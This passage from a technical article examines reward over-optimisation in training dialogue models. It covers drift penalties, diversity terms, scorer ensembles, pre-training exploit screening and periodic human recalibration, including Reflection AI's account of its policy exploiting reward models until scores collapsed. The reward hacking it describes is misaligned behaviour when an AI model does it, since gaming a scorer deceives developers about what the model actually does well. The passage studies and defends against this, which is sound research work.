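A drift penalty limits over-optimisation but doesn't correct the flaws in the reward. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. A developer still has to find the best stopping point, which requires an independent measure, such as human ratings of replies from several stages of training.

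Penalising one fault often leaves others in place. The 2024 work on DPO found that correcting for length did not cure over-optimisation and might make it worse. Similarly, the Stanford team's length-based reward led to new ways of gaming it.

Yoshida and colleagues recommend measuring the diversity of replies and scoring each impression more purely, but tested neither. A simple diversity term could penalise a reply according to the share of replies in a batch that it closely matches, counting only replies to other contexts. If "I think it's good" scores 5.5 and matches 60 per cent of the batch, a penalty of 1 times that share would reduce its reward to 4.9, below that of a more specific reply that scores 5.2 and has no close matches. But the term could also reward replies that are unusual because they are irrelevant, so it would need a separate check on relevance.

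The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues' sales agent, which was trained with rules against repetition and repeated itself far less than a GRPO version. Those rules addressed repetition between turns of one conversation, but dull replies can be a problem even when each appears only once per conversation.

### Using several scorers

An exploit that fools one scorer may not fool another. Suppose three scorers give an exploit 9, 5 and 5, and all give an honest reply 6. Averaging the scores favours the exploit, 6.3 to 6, while taking the lowest score favours the honest reply, 6 to 5. Taking the lowest is therefore safer here, but it makes the reward more sensitive to one overly harsh scorer.

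Aouad and colleagues list ensembles, or groups of scorers, among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation. They cite a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble also helps only if its scorers have different faults. Three reward models trained on the same crowdworkers' ratings would probably all give high scores to dull but natural replies. Combining one of them with a prompted judge might work better, but none of the dialogue studies here has tested that combination.

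### Looking for exploits before training

Developers can also look for a scorer's weaknesses before training begins. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) presents a way to screen judges for the flaws that reinforcement learning is likely to exploit. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an equation for how a behaviour spreads under GRPO. Beam is the company's first model with publicly available weights, and has 501 billion parameters. In simplified form, the equation is

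$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx c\, g\, \pi(1-\pi)$$

where π is the share of replies that show the behaviour, *L* is the logarithm of its odds, and *c* is a constant for the training set-up. The remaining term, *g*, is how far the behaviour's rewards lie above those of other replies to the same prompt, in standard deviations.

When 1 per cent of replies show a behaviour, π(1-π) is 0.0099, and when half do, it is 0.25. The behaviour's share of replies therefore grows about 25 times as fast at half as at 1 per cent, so an exploit can seem harmless for a long time and then spread quickly. Reflection AI measured *g* from a few dozen scored groups before training. A related equation predicted the gains in reward across 318 training runs with a correlation of 0.79.

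Yoshida and colleagues could have run a similar check by scoring dull replies alongside more specific ones. If the dull replies scored no better, *g* would be about zero and the equation would predict no change in the share of dull replies. Something else, such as unstable training, would then have to explain PPO's drift.

### New ratings for new replies

The most direct remedy is to collect human labels on the current model's replies and update the scorer. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing training into *k* rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds β*d* log *k* to the gold score. In the example above, at a distance of 8, two rounds would raise the score by 2.2, from 1.35 to about 3.6. This is a prediction rather than an experimental result, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. It must fail once the rounds become short enough.

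Reflection AI applied the idea while training Beam to be helpful in open-ended conversation. Every two weeks, the company collected human ratings of replies from its latest models and other companies' models on 200 to 300 prompts. Five annotators judged each pair of replies, and the label was the average of the three closest ratings. The annotators also rated nine qualities, including coverage, focus and tone.

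The regular ratings showed that people's priorities changed as the model improved. Coverage mattered most in replies from early, weaker versions, but focus became more important later. A scorer calibrated only once would have kept rewarding coverage too heavily, and the policy might have learned to write longer replies than people wanted.

Reflection AI used the ratings to recalibrate two scorers. One was a generative reward model, which compared each new reply with a fixed reply from another model and chose one of five levels of preference. The other was a separate judge for testing, which the company improved by trying different prompts on some of the human labels. This risks fitting the prompt too closely to a small sample. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which concerns AI agents, a judge matched human labels 80 per cent of the time on the 15 cases used for tuning but only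 51.9 per cent on the full set of 54.

Reflection AI still ran into reward hacking. In the first version of its training procedure, test scores peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. In the second version, which had stronger judges and better comparison replies, scores levelled off early. For the final version, the company fixed further exploits, and scores rose throughout training. Its measures against reward hacking included a length penalty and two extra graders, one for unnecessary content such as needless follow-up questions and one for withholding an answer. The company set the strength of each grader's penalties based on how often the problems it flagged matched human labels.

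The testing judge predicted that Beam would beat GLM-5.2, a rival model, 56.5 per cent of the time, and human raters preferred Beam 56.3 per cent of the time. This encouraging result suggests that the recalibrated judge still reflected human preferences after training. But the human test was probably too small to establish such close agreement. If it used about 250 prompts, its margin of error would be about six points in either direction.

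Reflection AI also evaluated its own model, designing the test, calibrating the judge and reporting the human results. The reward model's training prompts contained only the first user message of each conversation, so the results don't show whether recalibration would protect an impression that builds up over 32 turns. They also don't isolate the benefit of new ratings, because the company changed several parts of the procedure and doesn't report an otherwise identical run without new ratings.

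A large developer can afford regular ratings, but they could be a burden for a small research team. If five annotators each compare one pair of responses for each of 250 prompts, they make 1,250 comparisons. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per comparison, each batch costs at least $1,250.
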